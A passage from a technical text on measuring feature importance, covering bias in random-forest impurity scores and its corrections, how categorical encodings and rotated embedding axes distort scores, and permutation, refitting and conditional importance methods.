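Their example is Y = X + Z + ε, with all three variances equal to 1. The best single split on a normally distributed X reduces the variance by about 0.64, while a split on Z reduces it by 1, so the tree splits on Z first. Every later node contains only one value of Z, so all further splits have to use X. Half of the remaining variance of 2 comes from X and half from the noise, but X gets the credit for both. X therefore gets two thirds of the importance and Z one third, despite their equal effects.

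If X had no effect, the same formula would still give it half the importance, as much as Z. Split counts would overstate X's importance even more, because a fully grown tree on 1,000 people with different outcomes has 999 splits, and in this example 998 of them are on X and one is on Z.

### Earlier corrections

Conditional inference forests, which date from 2006, are the oldest remedy in common use. At each node, they first test each variable for an association with the outcome, then look for a threshold only on the variable they have chosen. A variable is therefore no longer more likely to be chosen because it has more possible thresholds. *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (Milletich, Downes and colleagues, 2026) compared feature rankings by how well other models predicted from the top features. Their version of the method came fourth of 17 on 22 classification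 datasets and third of 18 on 8 regression datasets. The tests are slow, though. For 1,000 rows and 50 variables, Li and Melikechi measured 363 seconds for a conditional inference forest and 1.2 seconds for an ordinary one.

Other remedies keep the trees and change the score. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, first established how large the problem can become. For continuous noise features that are independent of the relevant ones, the expected total MDI is at most

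C · d · log(np) / m,

where d is the maximum depth of the trees, m the minimum number of examples in a leaf, p the number of features and C a constant. Deep trees with small leaves are therefore the most exposed. If all features are categories with a limited number of levels, log(np) shrinks to log(p), so the bound no longer grows with n through that term.

Li and colleagues also rewrote MDI in a form that suggests a correction. At each split on a variable, the prediction for an example moves from the node's average to the average of one part. Adding up these moves gives the variable's contribution to that prediction, and MDI is the average of contribution times outcome over the training data. In the four-person example, the split at age 40 moves the two younger people down by 15 and the two older people up by 15, and

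(−15 · 30 − 15 · 40 + 15 · 60 + 15 · 70) / 4 = 225,

as before. The same four incomes determined the moves and then evaluated them. The corrected measure, MDI-oob, evaluates them on out-of-bag examples, those that the random sampling for a given tree left out. A useless split has no systematic relation to the outcomes of such examples. Zhou and Hooker (2021), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, also measure the improvement from each split on data outside the tree's sample. The later MDI+ of Agarwal and colleagues combines predictions for left-out examples with a penalised regression on the tree's splits.

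### Adding noise to the categories

Li and Melikechi propose a simpler method. They number the levels of each categorical variable and add a small random amount to every entry, uniform between −0.0001 and 0.0001 in their tests. A binary column with n rows then has n different values and n − 1 possible splits, like a continuous column, and the original category can still be recovered. With this noise added, X and Z each get half the importance in the example with equal variances.

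The correction divides the credit for noise among the features but doesn't remove it. With fully grown trees, the scores still add up to the total variance of 3, so X and Z get 1.5 each instead of 1. The ranking becomes fairer, but the scores still overstate the effects.

In their simulations, each dataset had 200 examples, 25 continuous variables and 25 binary ones. Five of each kind affected the outcome, and signal and noise had equal variance. The continuous variables were either independent of the binary ones or each correlated with one of them, and their effects were either linear or bell-shaped. The score was the probability that a randomly chosen relevant variable ranked above a randomly chosen irrelevant one, averaged over 100 datasets.

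| Method | Independent, linear | Independent, nonlinear | Correlated, linear | Correlated, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Random forest, noise added once | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Random forest, new noise for each tree | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Zhou and Hooker | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Conditional inference forest | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
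| XGBoost | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| XGBoost, noise added once | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The 0.80 for ordinary forests is weaker than it looks, because a method that ranked the variables perfectly within each kind but put every continuous variable above every binary one would score 0.75. Ordinary forests regularly did rank all 25 continuous variables first.

For XGBoost the noise made little difference and slightly lowered three of the four scores, probably because boosting normally uses shallow, penalised trees, which already fit less noise. The noise did help XGBoost when Li and Melikechi combined the scores with a procedure that selects variables while limiting the share of false discoveries. That combination performed best overall in their selection test.

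The correction also worked on the data that prompted the study, which covered 306 patients with bladder cancer and 425 variables for predicting survival at 18 months. Cancer stage, a well-established predictor, had a median rank over 50 random seeds of 36 in ordinary forests and 1 in forests with added noise. Its median rank was 2.5 with Zhou and Hooker's method and 40.5 with conditional inference forests. On thyroid data, however, selection with the corrected forest dropped two clinically informative variables that the ordinary forest had kept. Adding noise barely changed prediction error. Across 33 benchmark datasets, the median ratio of the error with noise to the error without it was 1.00 for random forests and 0.99 for XGBoost.

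### How the coding of a category changes its score

The number of possible splits that a raw input offers depends on its encoder. For 1,000 people in 15 occupations, the counts at the first node of a tree are:

| Raw input and coding | Columns | Possible splits, all columns together |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation, as a category the tree can group freely | 1 | 16,383 |
| Occupation, one-hot | 15 | 15 |
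| Occupation, target encoding with one average per occupation | 1 | up to 14 |
| Occupation, target encoding in five parts | 1 | up to 74 |
| Occupation, category embedding | 6 | up to 84 |
| Job description, text encoder then PCA | 30 | up to 29,970 |

The number of splits matters, but so does how they group the occupations. Target encoding with one average per occupation offers fewer splits than one-hot encoding, but each can separate a whole group of well-paid occupations from the rest, while a split on a one-hot column can only separate one occupation from the other 14.

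*Factors versus Dummy Variables in Tree-Based Models*, a textbook section, illustrates this with daily ridership in Chicago. A tree that accepts the day of the week as a category needs one split, with 4,400 rides at weekends and 17,300 on other days. With one-hot columns, it must separate Sunday (3,840 rides) first and then Saturday (4,960). If all seven days are equally frequent, the single split reduces the variance by 34.0, in units of thousands of rides squared. The two one-hot splits reduce it by 15.9 and 18.1, about the same in total.

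The difference arises when the tree can also split on other variables. A variable whose best split has a gain of 25 falls below the category but above the Sunday column, so the tree would split on it first only if the day is encoded as seven columns. If that variable is related to the day of the week, as a count of commuters is, it is then credited with some of the gain that the day would have received. Adding up the scores of the seven columns cannot recover that gain.

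Dingwall and Potts produced an extreme case with artificial data. The outcome was 1 if a category with 200 levels had one of 100 favoured values or if a number z exceeded 10. They added 100 weakly related variables that a perfect model would not need. H2O, a library that accepts categories directly, gave the category about 70% of the importance and z 30%. With one-hot coding in scikit-learn, the category's columns together got less than 10%, z 30% and the added variables almost 60%. When H2O was given the one-hot columns, its accuracy fell to about that of scikit-learn, which suggests that the coding rather than the software caused the difference. *Sufficient Representations for Categorical Variables* (2019) warns more generally that methods which favour a few strong inputs may largely ignore a category with many one-hot columns.

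The category's high score in that test was justified. But grouping levels freely would also raise the split gain of a useless category with 200 levels, so split gain is still biased when a tree accepts categories directly.

Target encoding has a further problem because the encoder has already used the outcomes. In *Out of (the) bag*, Smith, Biggs and colleagues (2024) generated pure noise, with one categorical predictor of up to 200 levels and a random outcome with three classes. They numbered the levels either alphabetically or according to the classes in each level. MDI was the same for both codings, presumably because each gives one ordered column with the same number of thresholds. Out-of-bag permutation importance and a bias-corrected impurity measure were correctly zero for the alphabetical coding, but both rose with the number of levels for the target-based coding. The software had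 computed the target-based coding from all the training rows, including those that each tree later left out. The out-of-bag corrections to MDI therefore probably need an encoder fitted without the examples used to evaluate the splits.

### Adding up the gains of one raw input

Split gains are easier to combine than coefficients. All gains in a tree are in the same units and every split uses one column, so the sum over z₂ to z₇ is the total impurity decrease from splits on the occupation's coordinates. Scornet proves that the sum for a group of coordinates can approach the variance of that group's effect on the outcome. The proof assumes that the coordinates fall into two continuous groups that are independent of each other, that the outcome is the sum of one effect from each group plus noise, and that the trees are deep but not fully grown and approximate the outcome well.

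The income model does not meet these conditions. Its job descriptions are related to age, so splits on the text coordinates can receive gain that would otherwise go to splits on age.

The number of columns also affects an input's importance when the trees fit noise. Li and Melikechi prove that interchangeable continuous variables with no relation to the outcome get equal shares of the MDI on average. If all 37 coordinates of the income model were like this, the job description would get 30/37 of the importance, or 81%, and age would get 3%. Adding noise to the categories would not help, because it equalises columns, not raw inputs. Even where the description's total importance is reliable, it cannot be divided among the description's words, and how it is divided among the 30 dimensions depends on the encoder's axes.

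## Why a score on an embedding dimension names no raw input

A neural network that learns an embedding for occupation places 15 categories in a six-dimensional space. Training determines the distances between occupations because they affect the predictions. Rotating the whole arrangement usually doesn't change the predictions, because the head's weights can be rotated to match. But it does change the coefficient or split gain on a single dimension such as z₄.

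### Rotating the axes

Suppose a categorical input has two categories with the embeddings A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and a linear head has the weights w = (2, 0). Multiplying each coordinate by its weight and adding up gives a prediction of 2 for A and 0 for B. Judging by the weights, the first dimension does all the work. Now turn the embeddings and the weights clockwise by 45 degrees:

| | Before | After |
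|---|---|---|
| Embedding of A | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Embedding of B | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Weights | (2, 0) | (1.41, −1.41) |
| Prediction for A | 2 | 2 |
| Prediction for B | 0 | 0 |
| Standardised weights, if A and B are equally common | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |

The rotation leaves the predictions the same but makes the two weights equally large. Standardising does not help, because it assigns all the importance to the first dimension before the rotation and to the second afterwards, when A and B no longer differ in their first coordinate.

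Papageorgiou (2026), in *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, proves the general result for a linear head on any number of category embeddings. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, one for which QQᵀ is the identity matrix (Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns exchanged). Multiplying a vector by such a matrix rotates or reflects it and leaves its length unchanged. Replace every embedding u by Qᵀu and the weights w by Qᵀw. The contribution to the prediction becomes

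(Qᵀw)ᵀ(Qᵀu) = wᵀQQᵀu = wᵀu,

which is what it was before, for every category. Each categorical input can have its own Q. The same substitution works when the head is a neural network, since its first layer also begins with weighted sums of the coordinates. Papageorgiou therefore advises against interpreting the coordinate values of an embedding.

The covariance correction for suppressors does not solve this problem either, because the activation pattern rotates with the embedding, from Cov(u)w to QᵀCov(u)w. In the example, it changes from (0.5, −0.5) to (0, −0.71).

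Separate training runs seem to end up with different axes. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained small language models with 12 layers and 768 dimensions that differed only in their random seed, then aligned two of them by the directions used to predict the next word. In the earlier layers, the two models' directions for the same concepts were still about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated directions would be in a space that large. Oskin also built fixed rotations into the network before training, and 25 runs with 13 different rotations all reached the same quality. These results show that the task itself constrains the axes very little, though they concern the internal layers of small models rather than finished text embeddings.

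Some pipelines rotate their embeddings on purpose. Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026), in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, compress a text embedding h with the formula

z = (h − μ)UR,

where μ is the mean embedding, the columns of U are the leading principal components and R is a random orthogonal matrix. The rotation spreads the variance more evenly over the coordinates, which helps when the next step rounds each coordinate to a few bits. Distances within the retained space stay the same. The individual coordinates depend on the seed of a random number generator, and so would a regression coefficient on any of them.

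### Rescaling and penalties

Doubling the first coordinate of every category and halving its weight also leaves the predictions unchanged, but makes that dimension look half as important. Papageorgiou notes that the weights can offset any invertible linear change of coordinates in the same way. If u becomes Mu, changing the weights from w to (M⁻¹)ᵀw keeps the predictions the same.

*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* ranks a variable by the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients. In the example, this score is 2 both before and after the rotation, so it does not depend on which way the axes point. But if both coordinates double and both weights halve, the score falls to 1. Without a convention for scale, the scores cannot establish whether occupation matters more than age.

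Whether training favours particular axes depends partly on the penalty. For ridge regression, the sum of squared weights is 4 both before and after the rotation. Papageorgiou's training objective penalises the squared entries of the embeddings as well, and a rotation leaves that total unchanged too. Such an objective discourages extreme scales but does not favour any rotation. For the lasso, the sum of absolute weights rises from 2 to 2.83, so the penalty favours the original axes.

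The axes that the lasso favours are not necessarily meaningful. For a weight vector of a given Euclidean length, the sum of absolute values is smallest when only one entry is nonzero. If a network learns the six-dimensional occupation embedding together with a linear head, and the head has a lasso penalty, the solution with the smallest penalty puts the entire effect of occupation on predicted income in one dimension, and the head ignores the other five. The random starting values determine which dimension it uses. If a text encoder is already fixed, training cannot rotate its axes, so the lasso generally fits a different model for each orientation.

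### Trees on rotated axes

Rotating the coordinates affects a tree, though rescaling them does not, because each split compares a single coordinate with a threshold. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard normal variables, and let the outcome be 1 when z₁ is above 0 and 0 otherwise. One split on z₁ removes all of the outcome's variance, which is 0.25, and z₂ gets no gain.

After a 45-degree rotation, the new coordinates v₁ and v₂ are again independent standard normal variables, but the outcome is now 1 when v₁ is greater than v₂. No single split on either coordinate can separate the two outcomes, and the best first split is at 0 on either one. If the tree uses v₁, the outcome is 1 for three quarters of the examples above 0 and one quarter of those below. The variance on each side is ¾ · ¼ = 0.1875, so the split removes only 0.0625 of the initial 0.25. The tree then needs many more splits on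 both coordinates to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase. Since v₁ and v₂ have symmetrical roles, each gets half of the total gain on average over a large forest.

Unlike in the linear case, the predictions change along with the scores, because a staircase fitted to a limited number of examples puts some points near the diagonal on the wrong side. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) tested this on ordinary tables with numerical columns. Tree-based models predicted better than neural networks on the original columns, but worse than them after a random rotation. Only the ResNet, a kind of neural network, stayed as accurate as before. The paper's explanation is that a rotation mixes columns that each have their own meaning, such as age and weight. *TabPFN* (2022) reports a similar test of three methods, including the boosting library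 LightGBM, in which only a plain neural network was unaffected.

Rotation can also help. *Regression Trees Know Calculus* (2024) compared trees and forests on eight datasets with no rotation, a random rotation, a PCA rotation and a rotation that follows the directions in which the outcome changes most. This last rotation did at least as well as the other three options, and sometimes clearly better.

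Unlike an age column, a learned embedding has no original orientation. Training the network again with a different seed may orient the vectors differently, which produces a different forest with different gains. Adding up the gains over all six dimensions only partly fixes this. In the example, the first split gained 0.25 before the rotation and 0.0625 after it. After the rotation, the forest would therefore split first on a related variable with a gain of 0.1, and that variable would receive some of the embedding's importance, as could happen when one-hot coding split up the day of the week.

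### Redundant dimensions

In many text embeddings, a large share of the dimensions seem dispensable. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) tested six encoders on 12 classification tasks and 14 retrieval tasks (finding the right documents for a query). With a random half of their dimensions removed, the embeddings kept about 95% of their performance in classification and 90% in retrieval.

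The same study then removed one dimension at a time. Removing any one of the 1,024 dimensions of the encoder E5-large left the average classification score within a few ten-thousandths of 0.714, and 430 of these removals raised it slightly. Takeshita and colleagues suggest that random removal does little harm because it takes out dimensions that lower the score along with useful ones. They found little support for other explanations, such as correlated dimensions or a few dominant outliers. Whether a dimension helps also depends on the task. For the encoder MPNet, which has 768 dimensions, removing a single dimension improved the retrieval score in 595 cases but the classification score in only 246.

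Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, cut far more dimensions. The encoder gte-Qwen2 lost very little accuracy on five classification tasks when they kept only the first 8 of its 3,584 dimensions. With two dimensions, it scored 76.34, higher than E5-large with all of its dimensions (75.69). Keeping randomly chosen dimensions instead gave similar results.

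In these experiments, any classifier was trained afresh on the shortened vectors, so the results show what information remains, not what an existing head relies on. Fukuhata and Kano (2025), in *Few Dimensions are Enough*, tested what an existing head relies on. They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model with 768 dimensions, on eight tasks and then switched off all but two dimensions at test time. The full model classified the sentiment of film reviews correctly 94.8% of the time. The five pairs of dimensions that did best on validation data scored between 94.2% and 94.8% on the test data. These pairs probably did so well largely because fine-tuning changes the whole network and can encode the same answer in many dimensions.

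The directions that a model can lose with little effect on accuracy need not match any single coordinate of its embedding. In *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026) studied models that embed images and text in a shared space. From a 768-dimensional embedding, they removed the 164 directions with the least variance, each a weighted sum of all the coordinates. Image classification accuracy fell from 91.2% to 91.1%, but to 89.3% when they removed 164 random directions instead.

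Heavy truncation does hurt in some cases, especially in retrieval. *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation* (Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan, 2026) measured this on SciFact, a test of searching for scientific evidence. The table shows the losses in points out of 100.

| Encoder and task | Kept | Loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | 2 of 768 | 0.6 | Fukuhata and Kano |
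| BERT, whether one sentence follows from another | 2 of 768 | 8.1 | Fukuhata and Kano |
| gte-Qwen2, clustering | 128 of 3,584 | 0.8 | Tsukagoshi and Sasano |
| E5-large, clustering | 128 of 1,024 | 13 | Tsukagoshi and Sasano |
| gte-Qwen2, retrieval | 512 of 3,584 | 1.5 | Tsukagoshi and Sasano |
| MiniLM, retrieval on SciFact | 128 of 384 | 3.4 | Loganathan and colleagues |
| MiniLM, retrieval on SciFact | 32 of 384 | 19.2 | Loganathan and colleagues |

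Averages can also hide damage to individual texts. Loganathan and colleagues found that when MiniLM embeddings were truncated to 32 dimensions, an average of 38% of a sentence's ten nearest neighbours stayed in its nearest ten, but this varied widely between sentences. Kisako and colleagues combined fewer dimensions with coarser rounding and found an even sharper contrast between tasks. At 0.01% of the original storage, gte-Qwen2 kept 99.5% of its classification score but only 5.9% of its retrieval score.

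Redundant coordinates distort importance scores. Suppose ten coordinates of the job description carry the same information about seniority, with a combined effect of $10,000. Ridge regression gives each a weight of 1,000, so another coordinate with an effect of $3,000 ranks above each of them. A tree gives most of the gain to whichever of the ten it splits on. Removing any one of them and refitting changes almost nothing, which would suggest that none of them matters. Shuffling the whole description at once, which the next section describes, avoids this error.

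### Carrying weights back through a linear encoder

Each coordinate of an embedding can also mix several raw inputs. If the encoder is linear, this does no lasting harm. Let the encoder compute h = Ax with a fixed matrix A, and let the head compute b + wᵀh. Then

f(x) = b + wᵀAx = b + (Aᵀw)ᵀx.

The entries of Aᵀw are ordinary coefficients on the raw inputs, and they are exact for every example. If the encoder first subtracts a mean, as PCA does, only the intercept b changes.

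Take standardised age x₁ and standardised schooling x₂, and suppose that they are positively correlated. PCA then forms the components

h₁ = (x₁ + x₂) / √2 and h₂ = (x₁ − x₂) / √2.

The earlier income regression had standardised coefficients of 4,800 for age and 6,000 for schooling. Written in terms of the components, the same model has weights of 7,637 on h₁ and −849 on h₂, and neither number belongs to age or to schooling. Carrying them back recovers both coefficients:

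age: (7,637 − 849) / √2 = 4,800
schooling: (7,637 + 849) / √2 = 6,000.

Analysts mostly use PCA to drop components. If they keep only h₁, its weight stays at 7,637 because the components are uncorrelated, and age and schooling each get a coefficient of 7,637 / √2 = 5,400. These coefficients are correct for the shortened model, which can no longer give age and schooling different coefficients.

The carried-back coefficients do not depend on the axes either. Rotating the encoder's output replaces A by QᵀA and w by Qᵀw, and

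(QᵀA)ᵀ(Qᵀw) = AᵀQQᵀw = Aᵀw.

Rescaling cancels in the same way. This is useful for category embeddings because, as Guo and Berkhahn pointed out, looking up a row is a linear operation on one-hot columns. If E is the embedding table, with one row per category, the coefficients carried back to the one-hot columns are Ew. In the example with A and B, they are 2 and 0, whichever way the axes point. With a linear head, the income model's six weights w₂ to w₇ become 15 dollar amounts, one for each occupation.

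Subtracting one of these amounts from another gives the difference in predicted income between two people with the same age and description but different occupations. The standard deviation of the amounts across the people in the data would be a reasonable single score for occupation. It is in dollars and does not change with the rotation or scale of the embedding. The earlier warnings about correlated inputs and suppressors still apply because these amounts are regression coefficients.

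A tree head has no weights to map back to the raw inputs. A split on h₁ tests whether the sum of age and schooling is above a threshold. The gain is for the sum as a whole, and no formula divides it between the two inputs.

### Non-linear encoders

A language model has no fixed matrix A. It combines words through attention, which replaces the vector at each position with a weighted average of vectors from the whole text, and the weights in that average depend on the words. The closest equivalent to A is the Jacobian J(x), a table of the derivatives of every encoded coordinate with respect to every input. For a small change δ,

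T(x + δ) ≈ T(x) + J(x)δ.

The weights carried back to the raw inputs are now J(x)ᵀw. This has the same form as before, but the matrix can change with x. A raw input has a single coefficient only if its entry in J(x)ᵀw is the same for all x.

A toy encoder with two words shows what can go wrong. Let x₁ be 1 if a job description contains "manager" and x₂ be 1 if it contains "assistant". The encoder computes

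h₁ = x₁ − 0.8 · x₁x₂ and h₂ = x₂,

and the head has weights of 20,000 on h₁ and 2,000 on h₂.

| Description | h₁ | h₂ | Contribution to predicted income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| "assistant" | 0 | 1 | $2,000 |
| "manager" | 1 | 0 | $20,000 |
| "assistant manager" | 0.2 | 1 | $6,000 |

Adding "manager" raises the prediction by $20,000 in an empty description and by $4,000 next to "assistant". Adding "assistant" raises it by $2,000 on its own and lowers it by $14,000 next to "manager". The weight of 2,000 on h₂ describes the effect of "assistant" only when "manager" is absent, even though h₂ depends only on "assistant".

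A word's effect can always be averaged over the data, but the average need not match the effect on any individual prediction. If a share p of the descriptions contains "manager", the average effect of adding "assistant" is 2,000 − 16,000p. This is zero when one description in eight contains "manager", even though adding "assistant" changes every prediction. Gradient-based attributions, covered in a later section, use J(x) for one example at a time, so they do not need a common coefficient.

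### Two encoders in a row

The job description in the income model passes through a language model and then through PCA. To add the second stage to the toy example, suppose that PCA again forms the sum and the difference of h₁ and h₂, each divided by √2. The same predictions now require weights of 15,556 and 12,728 on the two components. Working backwards from the head gives:

| Scores for | Values | Valid for |
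|---|---|---|
| The two principal components | 15,556 and 12,728 | all descriptions |
| The encoder's outputs h₁ and h₂ | 20,000 and 2,000 | all descriptions |
| "manager" | 20,000 or 4,000 | depends on "assistant" |
| "assistant" | 2,000 or −14,000 | depends on "manager" |

The weights on the components are both positive and similar in size. They give no indication that one of the words usually matters far more than the other or that its effect can be negative.

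Dropping the second component changes the model. The remaining weight of 15,556 is equivalent to a weight of 11,000 on both h₁ and h₂. A description with only "manager" now adds $11,000, as does one with only "assistant", while "assistant manager" adds $13,200, more than "manager" alone. PCA selects components by variance, without regard to income, so it removed the distinction between "manager" and "assistant" before the head could use it.

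The full income model has 30 weights, w₈ to w₃₇, on the text coordinates. If the head is linear, these can be converted exactly, back through PCA, into weights on the language model's own dimensions, of which there may be thousands. But those dimensions are redundant, their axes are largely arbitrary, and how they depend on the words differs for every description. If the head is a forest, its importance scores can't even be converted back through PCA. If the encoder takes the whole row as text, as in *TabEmbed*, age goes through the same stages and has no coefficient of its own either.

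### Networks with preferred axes

One objection is that the axes of some trained networks are not arbitrary. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) explains that rotating a language model's internal coordinates together with its weight matrices should leave its function unchanged, yet training tends to favour certain axes. One suspected cause is Adam, a common training algorithm, which scales each weight's update separately.

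de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured this preference in 12 language models. They compared the models' coordinates with several targets, including the coordinates of other models, recordings of human brain activity and linguistic features such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. For each target they picked the single best-correlated coordinate on one set of examples and measured the correlation on another. They then repeated the test after random rotations and after a rotation optimised for the targets.

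The original axes were consistently better than random ones, but only slightly. In the comparison between models, the average correlation was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, while the optimised rotation did much better. The original axes' advantage was close to zero before training and grew during training. de Varda and colleagues also found that a ridge regression predicting a linguistic feature concentrated its weights on fewer coordinates with the original axes than with random ones. They examined the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of the model adds. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) predicts preferred axes in other parts of the network but not in the residual stream, so the cause is still uncertain.

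Other encoders order their dimensions deliberately. Matryoshka training also trains shortened versions of each vector, so that the first dimensions work without the rest. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) found that the first dimensions of three such encoders grouped texts by category better than the same number taken from the end or from a shuffled vector. The practical advantage is smaller than the method's popularity suggests. *To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2026) compared encoders trained with and without the method on 24 tasks. Shortened vectors from the ordinary encoders generally performed just as well until about 80% of the dimensions were gone. Still, the first dimension of a Matryoshka encoder has a special position, which a random rotation would destroy.

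These findings weaken the claim that axes are arbitrary, but they do not connect an axis to a raw input. For example, the data determine the principal components, apart from their signs, as long as their variances differ, so two analysts with the same table will get the same h₁. But h₁ is still the sum of age and schooling, and its weight is not the importance of either. de Varda and colleagues add that a preferred axis need not represent a single feature.

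Suppose one coordinate of a text embedding did track seniority in every training run. Some encoders are built to have named dimensions like this. The coordinate's weight would then have a clear meaning, in dollars per unit of seniority. But "senior", "head of" and "twenty years of experience" would all raise the coordinate, and "assistant" would lower it by an amount that depends on the words around it. The weight would show how much seniority affects the prediction, but not how much any of those words does.

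## Shuffling and removing raw inputs

Shuffling occupation in the raw table gives a score for occupation itself, however many coordinates its encoder produces. When inputs are correlated, it is not obvious what to replace one with, because the others partly determine it.

### The permutation algorithm

scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a page of the library's user guide, sets out the calculation for a fitted model and a table of data:

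1. Compute the model's score s on the table, for instance its accuracy or its R².
2. Shuffle the values in column j and leave the other columns as they are.
3. Compute the score again on the altered table.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times with different random orders and average the K scores.
5. Subtract this average from s. The difference is the importance of column j.
6. Restore the column and move on to the next one.

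With an error measure instead of a score, the subtraction goes the other way, as in the general formula for perturbation-based measures.

In the guide's example, a ridge regression that predicts diabetes progression has an R² of 0.356 on held-out patients. Shuffling one of the blood measurements lowers R² by an average of 0.204 over 30 shuffles. The average drop is 0.176 for body mass index, 0.088 for blood pressure and 0.056 for sex.

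The result depends on whether the analyst uses training data or held-out data. In the Titanic example from scikit-learn, where the forest had memorised the training passengers, the two random columns scored close to zero on test passengers but clearly higher on training passengers. When every leaf had to hold at least 20 passengers, both columns scored lower on both sets. Scores on held-out data therefore show which columns help the model predict new cases, while scores on training data also reflect which columns it used to memorise old ones. A low score means little if the model predicts poorly, since a better model might make good use of the same column. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* points out that a model may use an input in a way that makes its predictions worse, so the score can also be negative.

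For a linear regression, permutation importance is closely related to the coefficients. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove that under squared error its expected value is

2 · βⱼ² · Var(xⱼ),

or twice the square of the standardised coefficient. The factor of 2 arises because a shuffled value is almost an independent draw, and the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one. The earlier regression, with standardised coefficients of 4,800 for age and 6,000 for schooling, would give them permutation importances of 46 and 72 million squared dollars.

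### Why the encoder's axes do not affect the score

Permutation importance depends only on f, the loss and the raw data. The encoder T and the head g affect it only through their combined predictions. Two pipelines that give the same prediction for every raw input therefore get the same scores from the same shuffles, even if one uses six coordinates for occupation and the other uses sixty.

The two-category embedding from the previous section shows the difference. Suppose A and B are equally common and the outcome always equals the prediction, which is 2 for A and 0 for B. Shuffling the categories gives half of the people the wrong one, which puts each of their predictions off by 2. The mean squared error rises from 0 to ½ · 4 = 2. Shuffling one coordinate of the embedding gives a result that depends on the 45-degree rotation:

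| What the analyst shuffles | Score before the rotation | Score after the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| The category, before the encoder | 2 | 2 |
| The first coordinate | 2 | 0 |
| The second coordinate | 0 | 2 |

If an input has its own encoder, shuffling it in the raw table is the same as shuffling its whole block of coordinates in a single order. For occupation, each person receives all six of another person's numbers. The analyst can therefore run the language model once on each job description, store the 30 numbers and shuffle them between people as a unit. Shuffling the 30 columns in 30 different orders is not equivalent, because it produces vectors that belong to no description.

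An encoder that takes the whole row as text, as in *TabEmbed*, has no separate block for age. The analyst can still shuffle age in the table, regenerate the text and encode every row again. This method is general, but it can require a lot of computation. With 10,000 rows, 12 columns and 10 repetitions, it takes 1.2 million extra runs of the encoder.

The guarantee requires the two pipelines to give the same output for every possible input, including combinations of values that no real person has. Shuffling creates such combinations, so two pipelines that give the same output for every real person may still get different importance scores.

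### Refitting and conditional permutation

Instead of shuffling an input, an analyst can delete it and train the model again. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a description of an R package for importance scores, give the formula for this leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) score as

LOCOⱼ = E[L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))],

where f₋ⱼ is a model that never had input j. In the income model, the analyst would delete the occupation column from the raw table, so that all six coordinates disappear, and then train the remaining pipeline. LOCO requires at least one training run for each input, and several if training is random.

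Conditional permutation keeps the fitted model and changes only how the replacement values arise. The formula is

CFIⱼ = E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))], with X̃ⱼ drawn from the distribution of Xⱼ given X₋ⱼ,

where CFI stands for conditional feature importance. Roughly speaking, the analyst exchanges occupations only among people of the same age with similar job descriptions. A welder may become a plumber, but hardly ever a surgeon.

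The three methods answer different questions:

| Method | Question | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | How much does this model's accuracy depend on the column? | New predictions |
| LOCO | How much accuracy would be lost if nobody had collected the input? | A new model for each input |
| Conditional permutation | How much does this model gain from what only this input contains? | A model of each input given the others |

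According to Ewald and colleagues, a non-zero conditional score means that the input carries information about the target that the other inputs don't, however good or bad the model is. A non-zero LOCO score means the same if both models are the best possible for the loss. A non-zero permutation score establishes a relationship between the input and the target only if the input is independent of the other inputs among examples with the same outcome, which is rarely true. They also describe an intermediate version that conditions on a chosen set of inputs. A doctor could use it to find out whether two cheap blood tests make an expensive one unnecessary.

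For linear regressions with linear relationships among the inputs, Hooker and Mentch's formulas show how the scores differ:

permutation: 2 · βⱼ² · Var(xⱼ)
conditional permutation: 2 · βⱼ² · Var(xⱼ given the others)
LOCO: βⱼ² · Var(xⱼ given the others), approximately.

Burk and colleagues tried the methods on 5,000 simulated examples with y = 2x₁ + x₃ plus a little noise. All four inputs have variance 1, and x₂ has no effect on y but is correlated with x₁ (correlation 0.8). The other inputs therefore explain 64% of the variance of x₁ and leave 36% unexplained. The table compares the values the formulas give for the true weights with the scores of random forests on test data. For the conditional scores, Burk and colleagues used knockoffs, artificial copies of the inputs that preserve the correlations between them.

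| Input | Permutation, formula | Permutation, forest | Conditional, formula | Conditional, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 8 | 6.67 | 2.88 | 3.06 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.004 |
| x₃ | 2 | 1.82 | 2 | 1.87 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |

The forest relies slightly on x₂, probably as a substitute for x₁. Conditional permutation reduces the score of x₂ almost to zero, but it also cuts the score of x₁ by more than half, even though x₁ is the input that matters.

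### Two copies of one input

In the extreme case, two inputs are identical. Let y = x₁, let x₂ be an exact copy of x₁, let both have variance 1, and let the model be
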